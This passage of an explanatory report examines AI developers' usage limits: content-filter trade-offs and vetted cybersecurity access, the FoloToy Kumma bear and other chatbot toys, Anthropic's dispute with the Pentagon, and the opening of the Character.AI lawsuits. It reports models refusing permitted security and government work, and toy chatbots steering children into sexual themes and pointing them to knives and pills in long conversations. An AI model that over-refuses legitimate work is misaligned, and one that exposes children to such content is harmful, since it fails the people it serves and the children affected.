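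A deployer can measure this itself. Azure can return a text's severity ratings even when the filter lets the text through, so a clinic with its threshold set to high can count how many legitimate messages a medium threshold would have blocked. At the strict setting's rate in the example, a sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 20 false refusals, which is enough for a rough estimate.

Missed harms are much harder to count than false refusals. The same sample would contain only about one harmful request, and the deployer would need perhaps 100,000 requests to compare how many harmful ones each setting misses. False refusals also produce complaints straight away, while a missed harm may be discovered months later or never. A deployer that adjusts its filter in response to complaints is therefore likely to make it too loose.

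### How vetting changes the trade-off

A developer often can't tell from the wording of a cybersecurity request whether it is harmful. A company's own tester and a criminal may both ask whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a program. With vetted access, the developer checks who the customer is and what the work is for, and then relaxes some restrictions.

Suppose, in the invented example, that vetting reduces the harmful requests from 100 in 100,000 to 2, and the filter remains as accurate as before. The strict setting would then miss an average of 0.1 harmful requests and the lenient one 0.6. The strict setting would therefore prevent half a harm more than the lenient one but add about 1,900 false refusals, or 3,800 for each additional harm prevented, compared with 76 without vetting. Even under the lenient setting, fewer harms would get through from the vetted group than the 5 that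 get through from the general public under the strict one, so the developer can relax the filter for vetted customers without accepting a higher rate of harm.

Vetted access depends on reliable vetting and on keeping other people out of vetted accounts. A criminal who stole a vetted account would get both the looser filter and the stronger tools, which is presumably why developers ask vetted customers for strict account security.

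### The security programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both developers are strict by default. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" and that the company is still reducing false positives in secure coding. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, tells customers they don't need special access to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

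OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The table compares its tiers with those that Anthropic introduced in October. Several tiers cover penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

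| Tier | Who can apply | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, for penetration testing and developing exploits, plus a specialised security model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Help with responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities |
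| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Help with penetration testing and developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Help with authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Developers set the strictest access conditions for their strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard restrictions apply to Blue customers and are relaxed only for Red customers. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding and fixing exploitable flaws, which even Red customers need separate approval to use. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limited release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attackers. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government.

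Vetted customers still face some restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI limits its customers to testing systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Both companies warn that their models may still refuse permitted work from approved customers. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards only for security work, so a vetted tester gets no extra help with biology, though its *Usage Policy* mentions a separate programme for life scientists.

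### What users and critics report

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom the filter blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved for access three hours later. The newsletter calls the block the right decision and suggests that Anthropic looks for public work connected to a particular organisation. That would favour people with an established reputation over equally honest newcomers.

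*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is more critical. Helton, a security researcher, asked about new configuration options in a common programming tool, and the filter blocked his question. Anthropic approved him for access within days, but he found the vetting "wasn't exactly robust", and the model then still helped with work that his approval expressly excluded. Helton therefore encountered both kinds of error: a false refusal before approval and a missed harm after it. His account dates from April 2026. Anthropic has since replaced its single level of access with three tiers, and it asks for much more evidence in the upper two.

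Helton compares vetting to the checks that banks must make on their customers, and wonders whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself in court. The two motives can lead to the same policy. If courts judged developers by a standard of reasonable care, a developer that had checked its customers would have a better defence, which would give it a reason to vet them. But it might do only enough vetting to look careful. No court has yet decided whether vetting would protect a developer, so the size of this incentive is unclear.

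### What vetting costs small firms

The cost of an application depends little on the size of the firm. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with no such credential must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
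- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A one-person firm without a credential cannot meet this test, although its owner could apply for Defense Access as an individual. Every Red Team customer must also run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network traffic. If meeting these conditions cost $20,000, a firm with two testers would pay $10,000 per tester, while one with 75 would pay about $270. The conditions are sensible for people with access to powerful attack tools, but they favour larger firms regardless of how carefully those firms work.

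Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. A small firm that wins a contract starting next Monday may have to do the job without the model. Users can also lose access. OpenAI apologised for a fault in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. They had to reapply with no guarantee of success, and support staff cannot overrule a verification decision.

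Anthropic also requires vetted customers to let it retain their data, unless they already have an exemption. A tester whose clients forbid outside storage may have to give up either the contract or access to the model.

A deployer can lose customers over a restriction it did not choose. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software reports that Anthropic's safeguards stopped most prompts and made the tool almost unusable. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, which did not yet have an application process. By August 2026, Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* described one, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic now lets users of platforms like Cursor apply for its two lower tiers through the platform.

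Firms that want to build a security product for their own customers face the tightest limits. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in customer-facing products and offers a partner programme instead. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists mostly large companies as participants, such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, with a few specialists such as SpecterOps. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service. It will consider a service in which the firm's own staff run the model and review the results, or a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, so a startup selling a security chatbot has to keep Anthropic's default restrictions, even if it has vetted all its users itself.

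## A talking toy built on an OpenAI model

OpenAI checks who its security customers are before it relaxes a model's restrictions. When the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tried signing up in early 2026, it found no comparable check on companies that wanted to put OpenAI's models into children's toys. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore start-up FoloToy, had run on OpenAI's GPT-4o until November 2025, when PIRG reported that the bear would discuss sex at length and tell a child where to find knives.

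### How the bear behaved

PIRG bought four toys with AI chatbots for its annual toy report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in full, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence. They tried the adult topics early in a conversation and again in sessions lasting from ten minutes to an hour. The toys sometimes answered the same question differently, and the report gives sample answers rather than a failure rate.

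On its default setting, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult. It also gave steps for lighting a match, but only after the testers used FoloToy's option to switch to a model from another developer, Mistral. Press accounts have confused the two models' answers. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, by Landymore, attributes the answers about knives and pills to Mistral's model, but Murray and colleagues, who ran the tests, attribute them to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

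In short exchanges about adult topics, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. When asked about cocaine, it called the drug harmful and suggested talking about something fun. Its answers got worse as conversations went on. After some talk about the cartoon Peppa Pig, a tester mentioned "kink", and the bear explained the idea, listed varieties and asked which would be most fun to explore. In longer sessions it introduced sexual themes that the testers had not raised, including role play between teachers and students. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, but they were surprised by how readily the bear escalated.

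OpenAI had described this weakness three months earlier, saying that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows longer. The other two toys performed better. Miko 3, a small robot, kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so each question was in effect the first. That makes a toy safer but also duller, a drawback much like that of false refusals. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the xAI model of that name, remembered more and still kept to its limits. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If Grok also ran on an OpenAI model, most of the difference between it and the toy that showed this weakness probably came from the toy makers' own safeguards.

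### The suspension and the return to sale

OpenAI acted within a day. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) quotes PIRG's statement of 14 November that OpenAI had "suspended this developer for violating our policies". By "developer" OpenAI meant a deployer, a company that builds on its models. OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children* says that FoloToy first withdrew only Kumma. Futurism reported that FoloToy then told PIRG it had stopped selling all its products.

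The withdrawal was short. FoloToy announced "a full week of rigorous review", according to MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, and Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that the bear was back on sale by 28 November. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules to its cloud system. The company's *Building AI Toys for Families* adds that owners cannot change these rules and that the rules do not depend on any one model.

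The evidence conflicts on which model the bear then used. AFP found that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But the web portal where owners choose a model offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1, which led Landymore to infer that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Neither company confirmed this. Landymore reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or bought access through a reseller. Most likely, OpenAI never reinstated the company and Coze became the default.

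The bear had improved when PIRG tested it again in December 2025. It no longer explained kink or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's tests for 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. FoloToy changed its safeguards and apparently its model at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped more.

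### What the policy required and how OpenAI could learn of a breach

OpenAI did not forbid the use of its models in toys. When PIRG asked about them, OpenAI pointed to its usage policy, which required companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate sexual or violent content, but left companies to decide how. OpenAI offered tools for detecting harmful text, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers had to use them.

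A developer can learn of a breach through its own monitoring, complaints or the press. OpenAI told reporters that it runs classifiers on the use of its models, which it could not do with a downloaded copy of Whisper. The classifiers have access to text but not to the speaker's age. Much of what Kumma said would have been acceptable in a product for adults, so a classifier would also need information showing that the words came from a teddy bear. The deployer's standing instructions to the model might provide this if they mention children.

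OpenAI may not know which toys use its models. Alilo, the maker of a talking plastic bunny, came under scrutiny in December 2025. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked* reports that OpenAI had seen no activity from Alilo's internet domain and was investigating. Asking customers at sign-up whether their product is for minors would help. A dishonest toy maker could lie, but honest answers would give developers a list of products that deserve closer monitoring. PIRG found that only Anthropic asked this question, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked nothing of substance. PIRG's researchers built a simulated teddy bear on three companies' platforms in under 15 minutes each.

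Complaints are a weak source of information for the model developer. A young child won't report a strange answer, and a parent who overhears one will probably write to the toy maker instead. Miko's packaging did not name its model, and Curio disclosed its suppliers only in its privacy policy.

That leaves outsiders such as PIRG, whose report evidently prompted the suspension. In its public statements on the case, OpenAI has not mentioned any earlier warning from its own monitoring. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, when campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site, so it tested at most about one in seven of those available there.

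### What a small toy maker has to lose

OpenAI's written rules allowed less harm than FoloToy tolerated in practice. OpenAI had much more at stake. It had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and was facing a wrongful-death suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT. A scandal about a teddy bear could damage both its sales to other toy makers and its standing in court, while FoloToy, a start-up selling $99 bears, had no such business to protect.

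As an invented example, suppose a harmful conversation costs the toy maker an average of $100, about the price of a refund, and costs its supplier $2,500 in lost business and legal risk. If safety were equally expensive for both, the toy maker would tolerate five times the supplier's rate of harmful conversations under the square-root formula. A very large claim against the toy maker would do little to narrow the gap, because a judgment-proof firm cannot lose more than it owns.

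Being small can also make a firm more careful, because a start-up known for a single bear may not survive that toy's failure, while a large company can. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and said it was the only one of the three start-ups in PIRG's report to suspend sales. But it did so after the report appeared, and its website had not claimed strong safeguards before then. The threat to its reputation seems to have influenced the company only once outsiders had examined its toy.

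OpenAI also tolerated more risk than its policy suggests, since it did not ask even one screening question at sign-up. Its fee from one small toy maker would hardly cover a careful review. But OpenAI could use the same review process for every toy maker, and PIRG found more than 20 toys that claimed to use OpenAI's models.

### Cutting off access as a sanction

A developer can suspend a customer much faster than it can sue one, and it needs nobody's permission. OpenAI loses little revenue by suspending a small customer, which can't push back the way a customer like the US Defense Department can. Suspension can severely harm the deployer, because a toy whose speech comes from a remote model stops talking when the supplier cuts the connection, even for families who have already paid for it. FoloToy was less exposed than most because its bear could already run on other models.

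It is hard to say how much of FoloToy's response was due to the suspension. In its statements, FoloToy presents the pause in sales as its own choice and attributes it to the report's findings, without mentioning OpenAI. Bad publicity alone might have prompted the same response.

A suspension can't undo past conversations, so its value depends mostly on whether the threat of one makes deployers careful beforehand. Suppose stricter safeguards would cost a toy maker $40,000 a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of suspension.

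| If suspended, the toy maker | Loss from suspension | Expected yearly loss | Are the safeguards worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to another model within a week | $20,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Finds no other supplier before Christmas | $500,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

In the first case, better monitoring would not help, because even a firm certain to be caught would lose only $20,000. How easily the firm can change supplier matters more, and FoloToy was selling again in time for Christmas. Developers could strengthen the threat of suspension by sharing the names of suspended customers, but a firm suspended by mistake would then be shut out everywhere.

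When a toy maker changes supplier, the first developer also loses its influence over the toy. If the new supplier is laxer, or the toy maker runs a model with public weights on its own servers, children may be worse off. That did not happen with Kumma, perhaps because journalists and PIRG were still watching. A little-known toy maker could have switched models and changed nothing else.

### Children whom the developers' own products exclude

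OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it supplied companies that make toys for younger children. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, argues that developers with no child-safe chatbot of their own are leaving children's safety to "unvetted third parties". Other developers have similar gaps between their rules for consumers and for businesses. The table shows these rules as of March 2026, drawing on Landymore and on NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report.

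| Developer | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for companies that build on its models | Asked about children at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Must keep minors safe | No |
| Google | 13 | No services aimed at, or likely to attract, under-18s | No |
| Anthropic | 18 | Must add age-appropriate safeguards and disclose the use of AI | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | Business terms lack the under-13 ban | No |

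OpenAI replied that its strict policies on minors apply to every company using its API and that it takes action against companies that break them. It gave a similar reply after the Kumma report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The reply answers the charge that toy makers face no rules, but it doesn't explain why a child too young to use ChatGPT may talk to the same model through a toy bear.

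One possible explanation, which OpenAI did not offer, is that a general chatbot has to cope with any question, while a toy maker can restrict its product to games and stories and refuse everything else. The toy maker may therefore be better placed than OpenAI to make the product safe for a five-year-old, and Curio's rocket suggests that this can work. But the argument fails if nobody checks that the toy maker has made the product safe. OpenAI already verifies penetration testers, and it could ask a toy maker for test results on long conversations, which would cost far less.

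Developers would also need to check compliance with a complete ban. Google prohibits the use of its models in services for children, but PIRG found five toys advertised as running on Gemini models. Some toy makers misspelled the names of the models they advertised, so not all of these claims are reliable. Anthropic's question is an incomplete check too, because customers who signed up as individuals did not see the company's extra terms about minors.

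### Later tests and California's ban

Not every AI toy improved as Kumma did. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, reported that 27% of the outputs in its tests of other AI toys were inappropriate for children. Testers try to provoke bad answers, so the rate in ordinary play is probably lower. In PIRG's tests for 2026, Alilo's bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a review, and GoLabs' AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' safeguards weakened as conversations went on, as PIRG had found with Kumma a year earlier.

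Campaigners have since turned to shops, which can block a toy whatever model it uses. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Many of the Amazon listings they found promoted toys for children as young as three but had an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that sellers must obey the law, and neither company promised a suspension in its published response. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had already pulled two tested toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

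In March, US senators pressed federal regulators about the data that AI toys collect, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026). A California law signed on 10 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans until 2031 the manufacture and sale of toys for under-16s that contain a "companion chatbot". The text sets no start date, though toynews-online.biz gives 1 January. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* describes the ban as a pause while lawmakers write safety standards.

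The ban applies to whoever makes or sells the toy, so it probably doesn't reach a company that only supplies the model. In effect it sets deployers a safety floor that no chatbot toy can meet. The backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe cannot occur if no product is on sale, but the ban removes carefully restricted toys along with recklessly designed ones. Toy makers may dispute what counts as a companion chatbot, since the definition refers to sustaining a relationship "across multiple interactions". Although Miko 3 told a tester that it would feel very sad if she left, a robot that stores nothing from one question to the next might fall outside the definition.

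## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon

OpenAI had more bargaining power than FoloToy, but Anthropic had no such advantage over the US Defense Department, which wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself picks a target and launches the strike. In response, the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the company from its supply chain.

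### From contract talks to a ban

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always excluded the two uses in dispute.

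In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, made the demand general policy in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. As the court quotes it, the memorandum required the "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

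Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

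Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department's formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

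### The department's case

The department mainly argues that the law should determine what the military may do, under the command of an elected president. In its view, an unelected supplier takes part of that authority when its contract forbids something the law permits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

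The department also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. A false refusal in combat could get people killed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that this dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The court added that restrictions built into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once.

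Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company showed, without being contradicted, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has it.

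The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery. At a hearing in July, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. The worry is reasonable, since testing finds common faults far more easily than rare ones. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other developer's.

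The department's spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, also said in February that it had no interest in the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans (which he noted is illegal) and weapons that operate without human involvement. The limits could still hinder the department because their boundaries are vague. An analyst searching a huge set of foreign messages will come across Americans, and a system that shoots down missiles may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. If the limits were in the contract, Anthropic could claim that a lawful operation had crossed one of them.

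### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake would be. He told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not trying to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

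Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully obtain records of what people buy, where they go and what they post online. Few agencies could afford enough analysts to combine these records into a profile of every citizen, but a model could do it cheaply. If that is legal only because lawmakers never expected it, a promise to stay within the law would not protect people from it. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

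Anthropic said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which weakens the charge that it wanted a veto, since a customer that can leave is free to ignore its supplier's views. But switching takes months, and a military in the middle of an operation may not have that long.

### Whether a better model would settle the dispute

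As Anthropic explained it, the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about the acceptable error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the department would let a model choose targets if it picked the wrong one no more than once in 2,000 decisions, while Anthropic would insist on once in 100,000. Neither would accept a model that errs once in 1,000 decisions, and both would accept one that errs once in 200,000. They would disagree about a model that errs once in 10,000, which only the department would accept. A higher price could help resolve the disagreement by paying for the training and testing needed to reach Anthropic's threshold.

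Greater accuracy makes mass surveillance worse, because Anthropic objects to tracking millions of innocent people even if the model makes no mistakes. In the formula for the tolerated rate, every output of such a use counts as harmful, so r is always 1 and no spending on safety can lower it. The only way to prevent the harm is to cut N, the number of outputs, to zero, which is why Anthropic refused the use as a whole. Vetting the customer, as developers do with security testers, would not have helped, because Anthropic already knew who its customer was.

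Money evidently did not decide the matter, since Anthropic kept both limits even though it risked losing a $200 million agreement and had three days' notice of the designation.

The two objections overlap somewhat. Anthropic feared that Claude would collect more than its user intended, which is a concern about errors that a better model would ease. Some people would oppose a machine that kills without a human decision, however accurate it was. Anthropic's stated reason did not go that far, although the company also appealed to its founding values in support of both limits.

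Legislation could settle the surveillance question, although engineering cannot. If Congress banned the kind of surveillance Anthropic fears, the department's standard of "all lawful uses" would also exclude it.

### What the courts decided

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, can review designations under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

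Lin acted first, in the Northern District of California. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March barred the agencies from enforcing the measures while the case continued. It did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from changing supplier. The breadth of the measures counted against the government. Lin pointed out in her opinion, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that they would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. They would also have prevented a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude from being a defence contractor.

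In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit section 3252, a statute concerning the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

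The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the department's action.

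| Measure | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (California) |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Banned military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California) |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Unlawful (California) |
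| Designation under section 4713 | Excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain, including through contractors | Upheld (D.C. Circuit) |

The wording of the statutes may explain part of the split. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. That language is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute than a clause about adversaries. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's words describe different threats.

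The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department moved against the company only when it refused a contract term. He added that the Constitution did not oblige the department to keep such a supplier. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael complained in his memorandum justifying the designation of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

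Each account seems to fit some of the measures better than others. The refused term is enough to explain why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor's customer service chatbot should matter. Lin's account explains that more convincingly.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether the surveillance that Anthropic fears would be legal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", a point in the department's favor. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

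On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under section 4713 stands unless the court changes it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment, so that may not be final either.

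### What rival developers accepted

The January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so the department's other suppliers have presumably accepted it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of the ban. By June, according to the trade news site MeriTalk, the department was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on its classified networks.

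OpenAI may have obtained some protection in another form, through a "safety layer" that it and the department reportedly agreed to. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was hardly neutral, since he wrote the memo on the day the department dropped his company and turned to its main rival.

Anthropic's contractual ban ruled out a whole use, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. A technical safety layer can block a request without relying on anyone's word, but like any filter, it blocks some requests it should allow and allows some it should block. A customer entitled to every lawful use could also demand that the developer remove any block on a lawful request.

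Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### What switching does to a developer's limits

Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer restrict the Pentagon. A developer's limit restricts a customer only if every capable rival insists on it too. Suppose each capable developer has a 70% chance of insisting on a particular limit and decides independently of the others. A customer with one possible supplier has a 70% chance of facing the limit. With two suppliers, the chance that both insist is 49%, and with five it is about 17%. Real developers watch each other, though, and seeing Anthropic punished probably makes the rest less likely to insist.

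Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026), so the Pentagon at first had no ready substitute. It gave itself about six months, until 29 September, to remove Claude. In June Michael said that the switch was about two-thirds complete and had caused little disruption. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, Anthropic's head start gave it only a few months of bargaining power.

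A developer that loses an ordinary customer loses that customer's fees. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which a company of Anthropic's size could do without. But Anthropic told the court that the wider penalties, if they all stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. This is a litigant's own estimate and may be high, but more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts, and one partner had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

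Lin's ruling removed the broadest of these penalties, but the D.C. Circuit left one in place that affects more than the department's own purchases. A contractor that uses Claude in its work for the department must find another model for that work, and may prefer to use that model for all its work. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and adds to contractors' uncertainty. Anthropic argues in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

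How much this deters other developers depends on where their revenue comes from. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose in March, just after the designation, according to Ramp's payment records, so a developer with a large commercial business can survive such a dispute. A developer that sells mainly to the government and its contractors probably could not, so it has good reason to accept "all lawful uses" from the start.

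Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, which brought it closer to the Pentagon's position. The Pentagon's switch to other suppliers ended the argument, but neither side changed its view of the last two restrictions. The people who might be tracked by a surveillance system or hit by a weapon had no part in the negotiations. If every remaining supplier accepts "any lawful use", those people's protection depends on the law and on the Pentagon's restraint.

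A developer has more bargaining power when it offers something its rivals cannot match. In April, soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, news reports cited by the Northern District of California indicated that the Defense Department's National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

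## The Character.AI lawsuits and Google's place in them

People harmed by an AI product are not parties to the contract between the companies behind it, but they can sue any of those companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the start-up that ran the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which did not run the app. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of using the app. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including those against Google. The case settled before trial, so no court has found that either company was liable.

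Character Technologies trained its own model and ran the app, so it was both developer and deployer. Garcia's case against Google depended on showing that much of the underlying technology had come from Google.

### What Garcia alleged

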